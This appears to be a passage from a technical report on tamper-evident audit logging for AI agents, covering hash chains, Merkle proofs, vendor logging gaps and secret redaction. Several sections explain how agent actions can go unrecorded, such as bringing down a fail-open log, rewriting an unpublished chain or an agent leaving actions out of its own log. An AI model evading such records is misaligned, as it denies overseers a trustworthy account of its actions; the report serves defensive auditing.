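On laptops, WorkOS chose to fail open, so the coding agent still works if the plugin's configuration is missing. By default, the proxy also rejects events from laptops it doesn't recognise, so an agent on a loan machine can work unrecorded unless the company turns on a placeholder identity. These choices keep engineers working, but they make it hard to tell a badly configured laptop from one whose owner switched the log off.

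"Fail-open" can also mean nearly the opposite. WorkOS's proxy has a switch that lets an administrator pause event collection. If the proxy can't read the switch, it keeps collecting events, which WorkOS also calls failing open. A buyer who hears that a log fails open should therefore ask whether it is the agent's work or the recording that continues during a fault.

An attacker who can bring down the log can act unrecorded if it is fail-open, or halt the whole fleet if it is fail-closed. A company could apply different rules to different actions, blocking payments and deletions until the log responds but letting agents go on reading documents. A gateway is the best place to enforce such rules, because a call can't run until the gateway lets it through, whereas a user can remove a hook from the client. The gateway can also write events to its own disk and forward them once the central log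 is back. Short outages then leave no gaps in the record, but events that exist only on that disk are lost if it breaks.

### A hash chain over three events

An administrator or an intruder might want to change a logged event. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint called a hash. Changing one character produces a completely different hash, and for a good function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

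In the chain, each event's hash covers the event and the hash before it. If *e* stands for an event, *h* for its hash and ‖ for joining two texts together, then:

```text
h1 = H(e1 ‖ start value)
h2 = H(e2 ‖ h1)
h3 = H(e3 ‖ h2)
```

Here are three events from the weekend when the invoices disappeared, with invented hashes cut to four characters.

| Event | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|
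| 1. List invoices | 0000 | a41f |
| 2. Void invoice INV-20418 | a41f | 7c09 |
| 3. Email the summary | 7c09 | e2b6 |

Suppose an administrator changes the invoice number in event 2. An auditor who recalculates the hashes will get, say, 19d3 for event 2 instead of the 7c09 in the log. The administrator can replace 7c09 with 19d3, but event 3 still contains 7c09 as its previous hash. Correcting that changes event 3's own hash from e2b6 to, perhaps, 5f80. With only three events, the administrator can quickly update this last hash too, and the chain is consistent again.

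An auditor who wrote down e2b6 on Sunday can still expose the change, because the chain now ends in 5f80. Without that note, the auditor cannot tell the forged chain from the original. Deleting the end of the log is even easier, because the first two events still form a valid chain after the administrator removes event 3.

### Inclusion and consistency proofs

To check one old event in a chain, an auditor has to recalculate every hash from that event to the latest trusted one. A Merkle tree makes this much shorter by combining the hashes in pairs. For four events, the log first hashes each event separately, which gives h1 to h4. It then calculates:

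```text
h12  = H(h1 ‖ h2)
h34  = H(h3 ‖ h4)
root = H(h12 ‖ h34)
```

An inclusion proof shows that a particular event is in the tree. To prove that event 2 is there, the company gives the auditor the event, h1 and h34. The auditor hashes the event to get h2, combines it with h1 to get h12, combines that with h34, and compares the result with the root. The auditor doesn't need to read the other three events. The number of hashes grows slowly with the number of events, so a proof for one event among a million takes only about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

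A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log contains the older version unchanged. Suppose the auditor recorded the root of the four events on Friday, and the log has grown to eight events by Monday. Monday's root is the hash of Friday's root joined with h5678, the hash of the four new events. The company sends h5678, and the auditor hashes it with Friday's root and compares the result with Monday's root. If the two match, the first four events are the same and in the same order. If the company had changed event 2 over the weekend, it couldn't find a value that produces Monday's root when hashed with Friday's. If the number of events in the older log isn't a power of two, the proof needs a few more hashes. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, relies on both kinds of proof.

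### Publishing the latest hash

All these checks start from a hash or root that the auditor already trusts. A company that holds the only copy of the log can rewrite it, rebuild the tree and hand over a new root. It could also keep two versions and show each to a different auditor. To rule this out, the company has to regularly send the latest hash to somebody outside its control, which is called anchoring. The hash reveals nothing useful about the events, so the company can publish it without the log.

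*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) compares several places to record agent actions. For internal audits, the paper describes a hash chain on storage that forbids overwriting as enough. If two companies have already agreed on an auditor, a timestamping service or a public transparency log may be simpler and cheaper than a blockchain. The paper recommends a public blockchain for disputes between parties who haven't agreed in advance on anyone to trust.

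If the company publishes a hash only once an hour, an intruder who takes over the log server may be able to rewrite up to an hour of events without contradicting any published hash. A dishonest operator could also delay publication, so someone outside has to check that each hash arrives on time.

### The design and cost of Agent Flight Recorder

Agent Flight Recorder combines all three techniques. Each event record contains the hash of the previous record, and every 100 events form a Merkle tree. The recorder hashes the tree's root together with the value from the previous batch and publishes the result on a blockchain. A missing batch leaves a break between published values, so a verifier can check the sequence of batches without consistency proofs. The recorder encrypts the full content of events and stores it separately, so it can give an auditor the keys to three events in a batch without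 revealing the other 97.

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the cost by adding one layer at a time. These are their results for 10,000 simulated events.

| Configuration | Median time per event | 99th percentile | Storage per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON log | 20.3 µs | 30.7 µs | 272 bytes |
| With a fixed schema and compact encoding | 6.0 µs | 10.0 µs | 476 bytes |
| With a hash chain | 48.2 µs | 76.8 µs | 477 bytes |
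| With Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 bytes |
| With signed blockchain transactions | 47.6 µs | 30.0 ms | 512 bytes |

The full system takes a median of 48 microseconds to record an event. That is about 27 microseconds more than a plain log, though the paper's abstract describes all 48 as added time. The full system also adds about 240 bytes. Recording is slowest at the end of each batch, when the recorder builds the tree and signs the transaction, but a production system could sign in the background. The call in the example record took 641 milliseconds, more than 13,000 times the median recording time, so speed is a poor reason to leave out a hash chain.

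The test provides less evidence about a large fleet. The team ran a simulated agent on one Apple computer and checked the pattern against only 38 events from real coding sessions. They didn't test thousands of agents writing to the same log at once.

Publishing once every 100 events would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These totals are based on computation measured on a test network and on assumed prices, so they will change with market prices.

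The researchers also tampered with a 10,000-event log at ten positions. The hash chain alone revealed 90% of edits and deletions, missing those to the final event because no later event contained its hash. Adding Merkle trees raised detection to 100%, but only publication exposed a second, forked version of the log. The 90% figure implies that the simulated attacker did not recalculate the later hashes. An attacker who did would get past an unpublished chain every time.

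### Recording the decisions behind an agent

The example record shows that version 14 of the agent voided the invoice, but not who approved version 14. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes one tamper-evident trail for such decisions and for technical events. It would cover the choice of model, the training data, tests, deployment, later changes and incidents. Each approval or waiver would have its own entry, with the person responsible, the reason and any conditions. After a harmful action, an investigator could check whether somebody changed the agent's prompt the week before and who approved the change.

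The proposal has three layers. Software and people produce the events, an append-only store links them in a hash chain, and auditors search and verify the result. If several organisations are involved, each can keep its detailed records private and give the others signed references to them. The researchers built a small open-source library to show that the design is feasible. They describe the overhead as modest but publish no measurements. The library records training and deployment in more detail than tool calls.

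Replaying the hash chain reveals entries missing from the middle of the trail, but it reveals entries missing from the end only if an auditor has a separate copy of the latest hash. Ojewale and colleagues' claim that replay confirms nobody has truncated the trail therefore holds only when such a copy exists. Their design makes publishing hashes externally optional, but it should be required for a log that might have to settle a dispute.

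### What a valid log cannot prove

A hash chain protects whatever the recorder wrote, including mistakes and deliberately false events, such as one sent from an employee's laptop. If an intruder takes over the machine that writes the log, everything it writes from then on is suspect, though earlier entries remain safe if their hashes are already published. The proofs also don't reveal events that never reached the log, and Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals.

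*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short proof that no signature can reveal an action the agent left out of the log. Suppose an agent sends two emails with the required approval and records both. The log, including its hashes and signatures, would be identical if the agent had also sent a third email without approval and not recorded it. An auditor who reads only this log therefore can't confirm that the agent had approval for every email.

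A second record that the agent and its team don't control can distinguish the two cases. In Zhao's teaching example, an agent's signed log contains three emails and passes every check, but the mail gateway delivered four from the same account. The extra email gives the auditor something to investigate, though it doesn't prove that the agent misbehaved, since a person might have used the account. Zhao also notes that refuting a claim is easier than supporting it. One genuine email without approval is enough to disprove "a person approves every email", provided the record of approvals is complete. Supporting the claim requires evidence that covers every email.

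Zhao recommends comparing the two records in both directions. For the voided invoices, the company would look for voids in the provider's log that have no audit event, which would point to a missing event or to someone else using the key. It would also look for audit events that record a successful void but have no match in the provider's log, which would point to a false or mistaken entry.

The limited experimental evidence supports this approach. Zhao cites a preprint, *Hearsay*, in which Dai and colleagues planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the record that an agent's own software keeps. A hash chain over that record exposed none of them, while a log kept outside the software exposed all 28. With so few cases, the result is best read as an illustration of the proof.

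Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest another approach for future work, which is to run the gateway inside a protected area of the processor. Some processors have such an area, and it can prove to an outsider which program is running inside it. This could show that nobody had modified the gateway's software, which would make it harder to bypass the recorder unnoticed. They don't claim that this would make the log complete.

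### Gaps in vendors' own agent logs

Audit logs can miss events even when nobody tampers with them. On 4 July 2025, a researcher at the security-training company Pistachio found that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the audit log recording that it had opened the file. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that this could happen by accident, and that a malicious employee could also cause it deliberately. Another security researcher had reported the same problem a year earlier.

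Microsoft fixed the fault by mid-August 2025 but told Pistachio that it didn't plan to notify customers. heise online's *AI assistant* also reported that the company had known for months without informing those affected. The fix covers new events but could not recover earlier file accesses that Copilot had never logged. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, records no direct harm. This is weak reassurance because anyone looking for harm would have started with the incomplete audit log.

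A second gap was in Copilot Studio, which Microsoft's customers use to build their own agents. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) reports that in late August 2025 Microsoft's log omitted four kinds of administrative change that Microsoft had documented as logged. Someone with editing rights could have removed an agent's login requirement, switched off the recording of its conversations, shared it with more colleagues and published the new version, all without creating an audit event. Knowles works for Datadog, which sells software to monitor such changes, but Microsoft reproduced the fault and rated it important.

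Microsoft restored all four events by October. When Datadog repeated its test in November, two were missing again. One returned intermittently in January, and Microsoft said in March 2026 that its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem. Both events were still unreliable when Knowles published her findings on 10 March.

MintMCP, a gateway vendor, reported that Anthropic had said its audit logs, Compliance API and data exports all left out Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. The newer version of the Compliance API, which is in beta, now includes Cowork for enterprise customers, and Anthropic describes this as closing a gap. The beta still leaves out Claude Code on the web and any sessions that run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms. A company that uses Claude Code both directly and through Amazon would therefore find only some of its sessions in the Compliance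 API.

Customers can look for such gaps themselves. Knowles created a test agent, made several changes that should have produced events according to Microsoft's documentation, waited 24 hours and searched the log for those events. The test needs repeating, since two of the repaired events disappeared again within about a month. A company could have a test agent void a dummy invoice every night and check each morning that the event has arrived with the right user, client and outcome.

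## How are passwords, keys and tokens kept out of the log?

Agents use credentials constantly, so a log of their actions will record those credentials unless its designers keep them out. No single defence catches every secret, because secrets appear in many parts of a tool call.

### How secrets get into an event

| Part of the call | How a secret gets there |
|---|---|
| Named argument | A tool takes the billing provider's key as an argument called `api_key` |
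| Shell command | The agent writes a token into a command that downloads a report |
| URL | A link to a private file contains an access code after the question mark |
| Header | A program logs a whole web request, including the `Authorization` line with the user's token |
| Tool result | A script prints its own settings, or a search returns a chat message in which a colleague posted a password |
| Error message | A database program reports a failed login and repeats the address it tried, including the password |
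| File contents | The agent opens a settings file to find out how to reach a database |
| Prompt | A user pastes a password into the chat |

Debugging output is a common source of leaked credentials. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load, from one online marketplace. They found 520 that leaked credentials, 83 of them malicious. In the other 437, nearly three quarters of the 1,371 faults involved console logs, debugging messages or similar output. If a script prints a token, the token appears only on the developer's screen when the developer runs the script by hand, but when an agent runs it, the agent's software captures the output and passes it to the model as a tool result. A log that stores tool results will then store the token too.

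A secret can also appear in unrelated output. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes an agent session that listed the programs running on a machine and the full command that started each one. One of those commands contained a key for Microsoft's Azure cloud as a fallback value.

Agents also read the places where people leave secrets. Elastic's *13 million tool calls*, which describes a log of coding agents on more than 1,100 of the search company's machines, reports that they constantly read `.env` files, where developers keep connection settings. GitGuardian (2026), which sells tools for finding secrets, traces about 28% of leaks to collaboration and productivity tools, which many agents can search. It also found 24,008 different secrets in configuration files for MCP servers. Only 2,117 of them were valid, according to *Agent Authenticator* (2026). That count comes from public files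 on GitHub, so it doesn't show how many secrets private logs contain, but agents on company laptops read the same kinds of file.

### Why a central log makes a leaked secret worse

A key in a settings file on a laptop is exposed to anyone who can read that laptop's files. Once the key is in a central log, copies also go to the SIEM, its backups, analysts' exports and the tickets they paste entries into. Someone who is allowed to read the log but not to void invoices could take a billing key from an entry and use it to void them. AuthZed's *Auditing and Logging MCP Server Activity for Compliance* gives the example of a gateway that logs the full text of every support ticket an agent summarises. If one ticket contains a credit card number, the company may have to remove it from gigabytes of records that it deliberately made hard to change.

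The security company Check Point documented how a record of agent commands exposed credentials. Claude Code saves the shell commands that a user has approved, including any keys in them, in a settings file inside the project folder. SecurityBrief's *Claude Code can leak secrets in public npm packages* (2026) reports that developers could publish this file without any obvious warning when they released their project on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Anyone who downloaded the package could then read the keys. Although this file is not an audit log, an audit log that stored full commands would contain the same keys.

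Services that monitor AI applications are also targets. In May 2026, hackers got into a cloud account belonging to Braintrust, which sells software for evaluating and observing AI applications. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*, they compromised AI provider keys that Braintrust stored, and the company urged its customers to replace them. These keys weren't in log entries, but a company whose log leaked would also have to replace any keys in it.

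Old entries remain dangerous. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested secrets that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked.

### Recording less

The most reliable defence is to leave out the parts of a call that might contain secrets. A developer first lists the fields that the log needs. For each call, the logging code creates an empty event and copies only those fields into it. If a vendor later adds a field containing a token, the token stays out of the log because the field isn't on the list.

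Copying everything and then deleting known dangerous fields lets new kinds of data into the log by default. Elastic's events contain a `raw` field with the original data from the coding tool, and Elastic notes that this field captured new kinds of data from the first day. Engineers find that useful, but the field could also capture an unexpected secret. Elastic states that its log leaves out file contents and prompts. To keep that true, someone has to check what the `raw` field contains whenever the coding tool changes.

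Limiting a log to a list of fields doesn't keep secrets out if one of those fields contains free text. Solace's log leaves out tool-call arguments, but it has an `error` field for failed calls, and an error message can repeat a password. An error code such as `login_failed` is safer.

A company can also choose how much to record for each kind of action. Kubernetes, a system for running programs on clusters of machines, has four audit levels. `None` records nothing. `Metadata` records details such as the user, the time and the action, but not the content of the request. `Request` adds that content, and `RequestResponse` also adds the reply. An administrator can therefore log full requests for ordinary settings and only metadata for stored passwords. Similarly, a company could log an agent's full arguments to a tool that lists invoices, but only metadata for one that resets passwords.

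Some products compromise by shortening part of what they log. Zscaler's *Tool-Call Audit Logging*, the documentation for a security company's MCP server, describes a log that includes arguments but reduces each successful result to a summary such as "15 items". WorkOS logs short previews of commands, though a token near the start of a command could still end up in the log.

### Redaction by argument name

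If the log does include arguments, the simplest filter looks only at their names. Zscaler's rule is:

```text
if the argument's name contains "password", "secret", "token", "key" or "credential":
    replace its value with ***REDACTED***
```

The rule ignores case and matches the word anywhere in an argument's name, so it also removes harmless values from arguments called `keyword`, `page_token` or `max_tokens`. Zscaler accepts these unnecessary removals for the sake of caution. A more serious problem is that the rule checks only names, not values. A token inside an argument called `command` is logged, as is the value of an argument called `authorization`, a name that contains none of the five words.

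According to MCPlexer's *Audit Logging* documentation, the gateway's default list of sensitive argument names includes `authorization`, and administrators can add names for each set of credentials. This helps with tools that use unusual names, but matching by name can't find a token inside a longer command.

### Exact matching against known secrets

A filter can load the company's current secrets from a vault (an encrypted store for secrets), search every text field of the event for each one, and replace any match. The best place for this filter is a gateway that already has access to the vault, because putting a copy of the secrets on every laptop would be a bigger risk than the log.

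Exact matching against a list of known secrets rarely removes anything harmless, but it misses secrets that aren't on the list, such as a customer's password in a support ticket. It also misses listed secrets whose text has changed, for example through encoding. Willison (2026) released *scan-for-secrets 0.1*, a tool that searches agent transcripts for known secrets before he publishes them. It also looks for common encodings of those secrets, such as the extra backslashes that programs add when they put text inside JSON.

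Credentials split into pieces are harder to keep out of the log. Xia and Park planted 852 fake credentials in 200 synthetic agent sessions, some of them split up or embedded in other text. Software that replaced detected credentials with labels still leaked 23.5% of them, because a reader could put the remaining pieces together.

Shortening a field before filtering it can also leave most of a secret in the log. Suppose a log keeps only the first 40 characters of each command, which cuts off the last four characters of a key. A filter that searches for the full key will miss it, but someone who reads the entry needs to try only about 15 million combinations of letters and digits to recover the rest. The filter should therefore run before anything shortens the text.

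### Patterns and randomness

Many providers issue keys in a recognisable format, for example with a fixed prefix and length. A pattern scanner has a rule for each format, so it can find keys that aren't in the company's vault.

For secrets without a known format, scanners often measure how random a string looks. The usual measure is Shannon entropy:

```text
H = −Σ p(x) · log2 p(x)
```

Here *p(x)* is the share of the string that is the character *x*. The word `password` scores 2.75 bits per character, while a string of 16 different characters scores 4. A scanner might remove any unbroken run of at least 16 letters and digits that scores above 3.5. But audit events are full of harmless random strings. The `trace_id` in the earlier example record scores 3.9, so this scanner would delete it and break the link to the performance trace. The randomness test should run only on free text, such as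 commands and error messages. The test also misses weak passwords, because memorable words aren't random enough.

Pattern rules can miss a key because of the text around it. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) generated fake credentials and varied the text before and after them. Version 8.21.2 of Gitleaks, a popular scanner, could detect nine types of key, but it missed six of them when the key was followed by a comma, a closing bracket or an `&`. This is a serious gap because URLs use `&` to separate values. The scanner TruffleHog didn't have this weakness, but it covered only six of ten types, and it found Amazon keys only when the matching secret key was also present. Mishra's own scanner missed every SendGrid key that ended in a hyphen, about one in 64.

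### Detection by a language model

A language model can use context, such as the words "the password is", to recognise a secret in an unfamiliar format. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small free model that marks eight kinds of sensitive text, including secrets. Companies can run it on their own machines, so the text doesn't have to go to another provider.

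The model's ability to find secrets depends heavily on context. In OpenAI's test on short synthetic texts, it found 71% of secrets when a clue came before the value, 42% when the clue came after, and 36% when there was no clue. Audit events often contain values without clues, so the lowest figure may be the most relevant. Unusual spacing and line breaks also caused errors. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that the model may remove harmless hashes and sample keys, and they don't present it as a guarantee of safety.

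Cleaning can also slow down logging. Xia and Park's fixed rules clean one turn of an agent's session in about 14 microseconds, but their optional local model takes 742 milliseconds, longer than the whole `void_invoice` call in the example record. A company could hold events in memory until the model finishes, or use the model only on the few fields that contain long text.

### Measured accuracy

Precision is the share of flagged values that are secrets, and recall is the share of secrets that the detector flags. For a log, recall usually matters more, because a miss leaves a key in the log that may still work, while a false alarm removes a harmless value from one event.

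*IssueGuard* (2026) tested detectors on reports developers posted on GitHub, and *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) used 194 credentials from the code of 113 web applications. The table combines their results with those of Mishra and OpenAI.

| Detector | Test data | Precision | Recall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruffleHog | GitHub issue reports | 55.4% | 93.9% | *IssueGuard* |
| TruffleHog | Credentials in web applications | 89.9% | 36.6% | *Secrets That Survive Everything* |
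| TruffleHog | 400 synthetic credentials of ten types | 100% | 60% | Mishra |
| Gitleaks | GitHub issue reports | 49.1% | 90.2% | *IssueGuard* |
| Gitleaks | 400 synthetic credentials of ten types | 100% | 80% to 90% | Mishra |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | Source code with credential-like strings | 74.7% | 96.5% | de Bourcy and colleagues |

OpenAI counted tokens of text, so a secret that its model only partly detected still adds to the score. The other figures are based on whole credentials.

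TruffleHog's recall ranges from 37% to 94% depending on the data, so no single figure can predict how it would perform on a company's log. *SecretSifter* (2026) explains part of the problem. The 198 credentials in its benchmark all came from one organisation, two kinds dominated, and the author knew about these kinds when developing a competing detector. Nobody else can repeat the test because the credentials are real. Mishra doesn't rank the three scanners, because ten types of credential are too few to show a statistically significant difference.

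None of these studies is fully independent, since each also tests a detector its authors built. *IssueGuard* reports about 92% precision and 93% recall for its model, and *Secrets That Survive Everything* reports 86% and 78% for its tool. The results for TruffleHog and Gitleaks are more useful because other people make those tools, though the researchers still chose data that suited their own work.

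The datasets also aren't made up of agents' tool calls. *SDLog* (2025) argues that fixed patterns work badly on software logs because sensitive values appear in unpredictable formats. Scanners can raise many false alarms even on ordinary code. *Argus* (2025) counted 370 from TruffleHog and 635 from Gitleaks in ten popular repositories. A company therefore has to measure a scanner's accuracy on its own events.

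### Keeping credentials away from the agent

An agent can't reveal a key that it never had. A gateway can make this possible by adding the key to each request itself:

1. The agent asks to run `void_invoice` and supplies the invoice number, but no key.
2. The gateway identifies the user and the agent and checks that they may void this invoice.
3. The gateway writes the first audit event, with the key's identifier in `credential_id`.
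4. The gateway fetches the key from the vault, adds it to the outgoing request and sends the request to the provider.
5. The provider replies. The gateway removes the key from the reply, in case an error message repeats it, and passes the rest to the agent.

The log event has to come from the agent's request, not the outgoing request, which contains the key. MCPlexer works similarly and records which set of credentials it used for each call.

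*Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens. If such a key is stored on an employee's machine, the agent and every program it starts may be able to read it. Moving these keys into a gateway takes work, and some local programs may not support one.

Xia and Park's SlotGuard protects agents that run on a user's own machine. It replaces each secret it detects with a fake value in the same format before the text goes to the model. If the model then uses the fake value in a command, SlotGuard inserts the real one before the command runs. In tests on 200 synthetic tasks with four models, the agents completed 89.5% to 100% of tasks with SlotGuard, but only 2.5% when generic labels replaced the sensitive values. SlotGuard leaked none of the 852 planted credentials, although Xia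 and Park don't claim that it detects every secret. It would help keep secrets out of an audit log only if the log recorded the text with the fake values, since the commands that run contain the real ones.

A gateway or a tool like SlotGuard can't stop a user from pasting a password into a prompt. Some tools also create new keys and return them in their results, and those keys aren't in the vault yet.

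### One call with four dummy secrets

In the following example, an agent calls an invented tool that exports invoices. All the values are fictitious.

```json
{
  "tool": "run_export",
  "arguments": {
    "api_key": "bk_test_R7mQ2xVd9LpT4sWz",
    "command": "curl -H 'X-Billing: bk_test_H3nY8cKe5JfU6gBa' https://billing.example.com/export",
    "callback_url": "https://hooks.example.net/done?sig=q9Zt4Wm7Xr2Lk8Vb&next=1",
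    "keyword": "duplicate",
    "page_token": "3"
  },
  "error": "401 Unauthorized. Sent header: Authorization: Basic YmlsbGluZzp3aW50ZXItNDI="
}
```

The first two secrets are billing keys from the company's vault. The third is a one-time code that an outside service put in a link. The fourth is the password `winter-42`, also from the vault. The error message contains it in Base64, a standard encoding that anyone can reverse.

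| Defence | `api_key` | `command` | `callback_url` | `error` | Harmless information lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed fields only, with an error code instead of the message | Kept out | Kept out | Kept out | Kept out | All arguments and the error message |
| Metadata without arguments, but with the error message | Kept out | Kept out | Kept out | Stored | All arguments |
| Zscaler's rule for names | Removed | Stored | Stored | Stored | `keyword` and `page_token` |
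| Exact matching against the vault | Removed | Removed | Stored | Stored | None |
| Known key formats and randomness | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed | `trace_id`, if the filter covers the whole event |
| Language model | Probably removed | Probably removed | Uncertain | Uncertain | Possibly hashes and identifiers |
| Gateway inserts credentials | Never present | Never present, if the agent has no other copy | Stored | Stored, unless the gateway also decodes and filters replies | None |

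Exact matching misses the encoded password even if the filter also searches for `d2ludGVyLTQy`, the Base64 form of `winter-42`. The header encodes the username and password together, as `billing:winter-42`, so Base64 groups the password's characters differently and produces different text. The filter would have to decode the header before searching it.

The randomness test catches the password here partly because encoding makes it look random. If the error message had contained `winter-42` unencoded, the test would have missed it but exact matching would have removed it, so the two methods work well together. For most tools, a company could record only listed fields, and apply both filters to the few commands and messages it keeps.

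The replacement text can also leak information about the secret. Chi recommends placeholders such as `[REDACTED:32chars]` because the length helps engineers debug a call. Revealing the length does little harm for a long random key, but a thief can use password lengths to decide which accounts to attack first. A fixed placeholder avoids this. If an investigator may need to recognise the value later, a keyed hash can replace it instead.

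### Where redaction should happen

The program that creates an event should redact secrets before writing the event to disk or sending it anywhere. Elastic's script, for example, writes each event to a file on the laptop, and a second program sends it to the central log. The script deletes local files more than 30 days old, so if Elastic removed secrets only at the central log, weeks of them could remain on the laptop. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) warns that malware can search application logs and other predictable places for keys.

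The program should remove secrets first, then shorten long fields, and then calculate the hash for a tamper-evident log. Hashing comes last because removing a secret afterwards would break the hash chain.

The filter can also crash. Chi advises that it should fail closed, meaning that the log never receives the unfiltered values. The program can still record the tool, user, client and outcome, and note that it withheld the arguments. A second filter at the gateway is useful because laptops may have outdated rules and shouldn't have the vault's list of secrets.

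### Testing with planted secrets

Chen and colleagues tested skills with fake credentials that looked like real providers' keys. They put the credentials in environment variables, configuration files and arguments, and gave each skill's credentials a unique marker. When a marker appeared in the output or in network traffic, they knew which skill had leaked it.

A company can test its log in much the same way. A test agent makes calls with a different dummy secret in each of the eight places where secrets can appear. Some of the calls should fail so that they produce error messages. The tester then searches the local files, central log, traces and backups for each dummy secret, including encoded and shortened forms. The tester should also check that harmless fields such as `trace_id` are still there, since a filter that deletes everything would otherwise pass.

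Mishra's results suggest placing each dummy secret in varied surroundings, such as inside quotation marks, before a comma or in a URL. The whole test also has to be rerun after every change, because a repair can introduce new faults. Mishra's first repair fixed all five faulty rules but made two of them fail when a hyphen followed a key, a case the old rules had handled correctly.

Language models are unreliable reviewers of the code that filters secrets out of the log. In *Towards Secure Logging* (2026), most models scored below 20% on cases of faulty redaction, though some were much better at spotting code that logged sensitive data directly.

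### When a secret gets through

1. Revoke the key and issue a new one. This comes first because nobody can be sure of finding every copy.
2. Search the provider's log for any use of the key since it entered the audit log.
3. Find the copies in the SIEM, backups, exported files and tickets, and restrict access to them.
4. Delete the value where possible. In a tamper-evident log, add an event that explains the change, so that an auditor doesn't mistake it for tampering.
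5. Correct the filter and add a dummy secret of the same form to the test.

If a customer pasted a password into a ticket, the company also has to tell the customer, because only they can change it. The law may also require the company to delete personal data.

### Keeping evidence in a separate store

Chi objects, with good reason, that a log without inputs and outputs can't show which call leaked a customer's record. If an attacker planted instructions in a web page, the tool result may be the only record of them. An investigator also needs the command if an agent deleted the wrong files. AuthZed, which sells software for managing permissions, would instead record each permission decision with the user and the resource. That shows whether the user had access, but not what the agent did with it.

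Taking out the secrets themselves removes little evidence, because `credential_id` already shows which key the agent used. Most of the loss comes from leaving out whole commands and results, and from removing text wrongly flagged as secret. A company can reduce this loss by keeping two stores. The main log contains the listed fields and is open to the security team. A second, encrypted store contains the fuller text for high-risk tools, and the `event_id` links the two. Only a few investigators can open the encrypted store, each gives a reason, and the system records every access.

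The restricted store still needs filters, because an intruder could use any key in it. Exact matching and patterns for known formats work well there because they rarely remove anything useful. The randomness test suits free text in the main log better, where losing a value matters less because the restricted store still has it.

Elastic has a simpler arrangement. It keeps everything in one system but hides the agent fields from general security staff, so only the small team in charge of the log can read them. A stolen backup could still expose all the records.

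## How can a leaked credential be traced if its value was never logged?

Suppose a developer finds the company's billing key in a public code repository. Revoking the key stops further misuse, but the company also has to find out how it may already have been misused. Searching the audit log for the key returns nothing, because the filters kept it out. For each event that used the key, the log therefore needs to record a value that identifies the key but can't be used to log in, such as a credential identifier, a hash of the key, or a keyed hash.

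Responders also have to search the billing provider's log, because a thief will probably call the provider directly, and that call would appear only there. They still need the company's own log to see which agents used the key legitimately, explain the provider's entries, and narrow down where the key leaked.

### Credential identifiers

In the example record, the `credential_id` is `cred-0096`, the key's name in the vault. Someone with access to the vault finds this identifier by looking up which entry contains the leaked string. The vault needs to keep a record of retired keys, since the leaked key may be one the company replaced in June. Each replacement key also needs a new identifier, or a search for `cred-0096` will mix events from the old key with events from the new one.

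Identifiers work well for short-lived tokens. A GitHub App, the usual way to connect a program to GitHub, uses installation tokens that expire after an hour. An agent that runs for a week could use more than a hundred of them, each with a different hash, so it's easier to search for the app's identifier.

An identifier may still carry some risk. HashiCorp Vault, a widely used product that stores secrets and issues them to programs, gives each token an "accessor". Nobody can log in with an accessor, but someone with the right permissions can use it to look up or revoke the token. Vault therefore hashes accessors in its audit log by default.

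The main weakness of identifiers is that they cover only registered credentials. If an employee creates a personal key and pastes it into an agent's configuration file, the company has no identifier for it. A hash works without registration because any program that handles the key can compute one.

### GitHub's search by hashed token

GitHub records a plain SHA-256 hash of the token. According to GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise*, events from outside the website show how the caller authenticated and include the hash in a field named `hashed_token`. This covers personal access tokens, OAuth tokens (which users grant to outside applications) and GitHub Apps. For events in Git, the system developers use to copy and change code, GitHub also records hashes of SSH keys and deploy keys, according to *Authentication Metadata for Git Events* (2023).

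A responder on a Mac or Linux computer first calculates the hash:

```text
echo -n TOKEN | openssl dgst -sha256 -binary | base64
```

The responder then puts the result into the audit log's search box, in quotation marks:

```text
hashed_token:"RESULT"
```

Small mistakes make this search return nothing. Without `-n`, the command adds a line break to the token, which changes the hash. GitHub's Windows script writes the hash in hexadecimal, while the values in GitHub's search example are in Base64. That example also omits the equals sign at the end of the Mac and Linux command's output. A responder who searches through GitHub's API also has to escape characters such as `+`.

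An empty search result could mean that nobody used the leaked token or that the responder searched for the wrong text. To find out which, the responder can make a harmless request with a test token, wait for the event to arrive, and search for that token's hash in the same way. If the search doesn't find the test event, the search method is at fault.

GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* lists the other fields in these events, including the account, the repository, the token's permissions and a `token_id`. Once one event matches, the responder can search again by `token_id` without handling the token.

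### Why a plain hash protects tokens but not short codes

Anyone can compute a plain hash, and the same text always gives the same result. The SHA-256 hash of `hello`, for example, begins with `2cf24dba` on every computer. Reversing the function is impractical, but a thief who has the log can hash guesses until one matches a logged hash. Whether this works depends on how many values the thief has to try. The table assumes a machine that computes a billion hashes a second.

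| Value | Possibilities | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice number with five digits | 100,000 | 0.1 milliseconds |
| Six-digit login code | 1 million | 1 millisecond |
| Eight random lower-case letters | 209 billion | 3.5 minutes |
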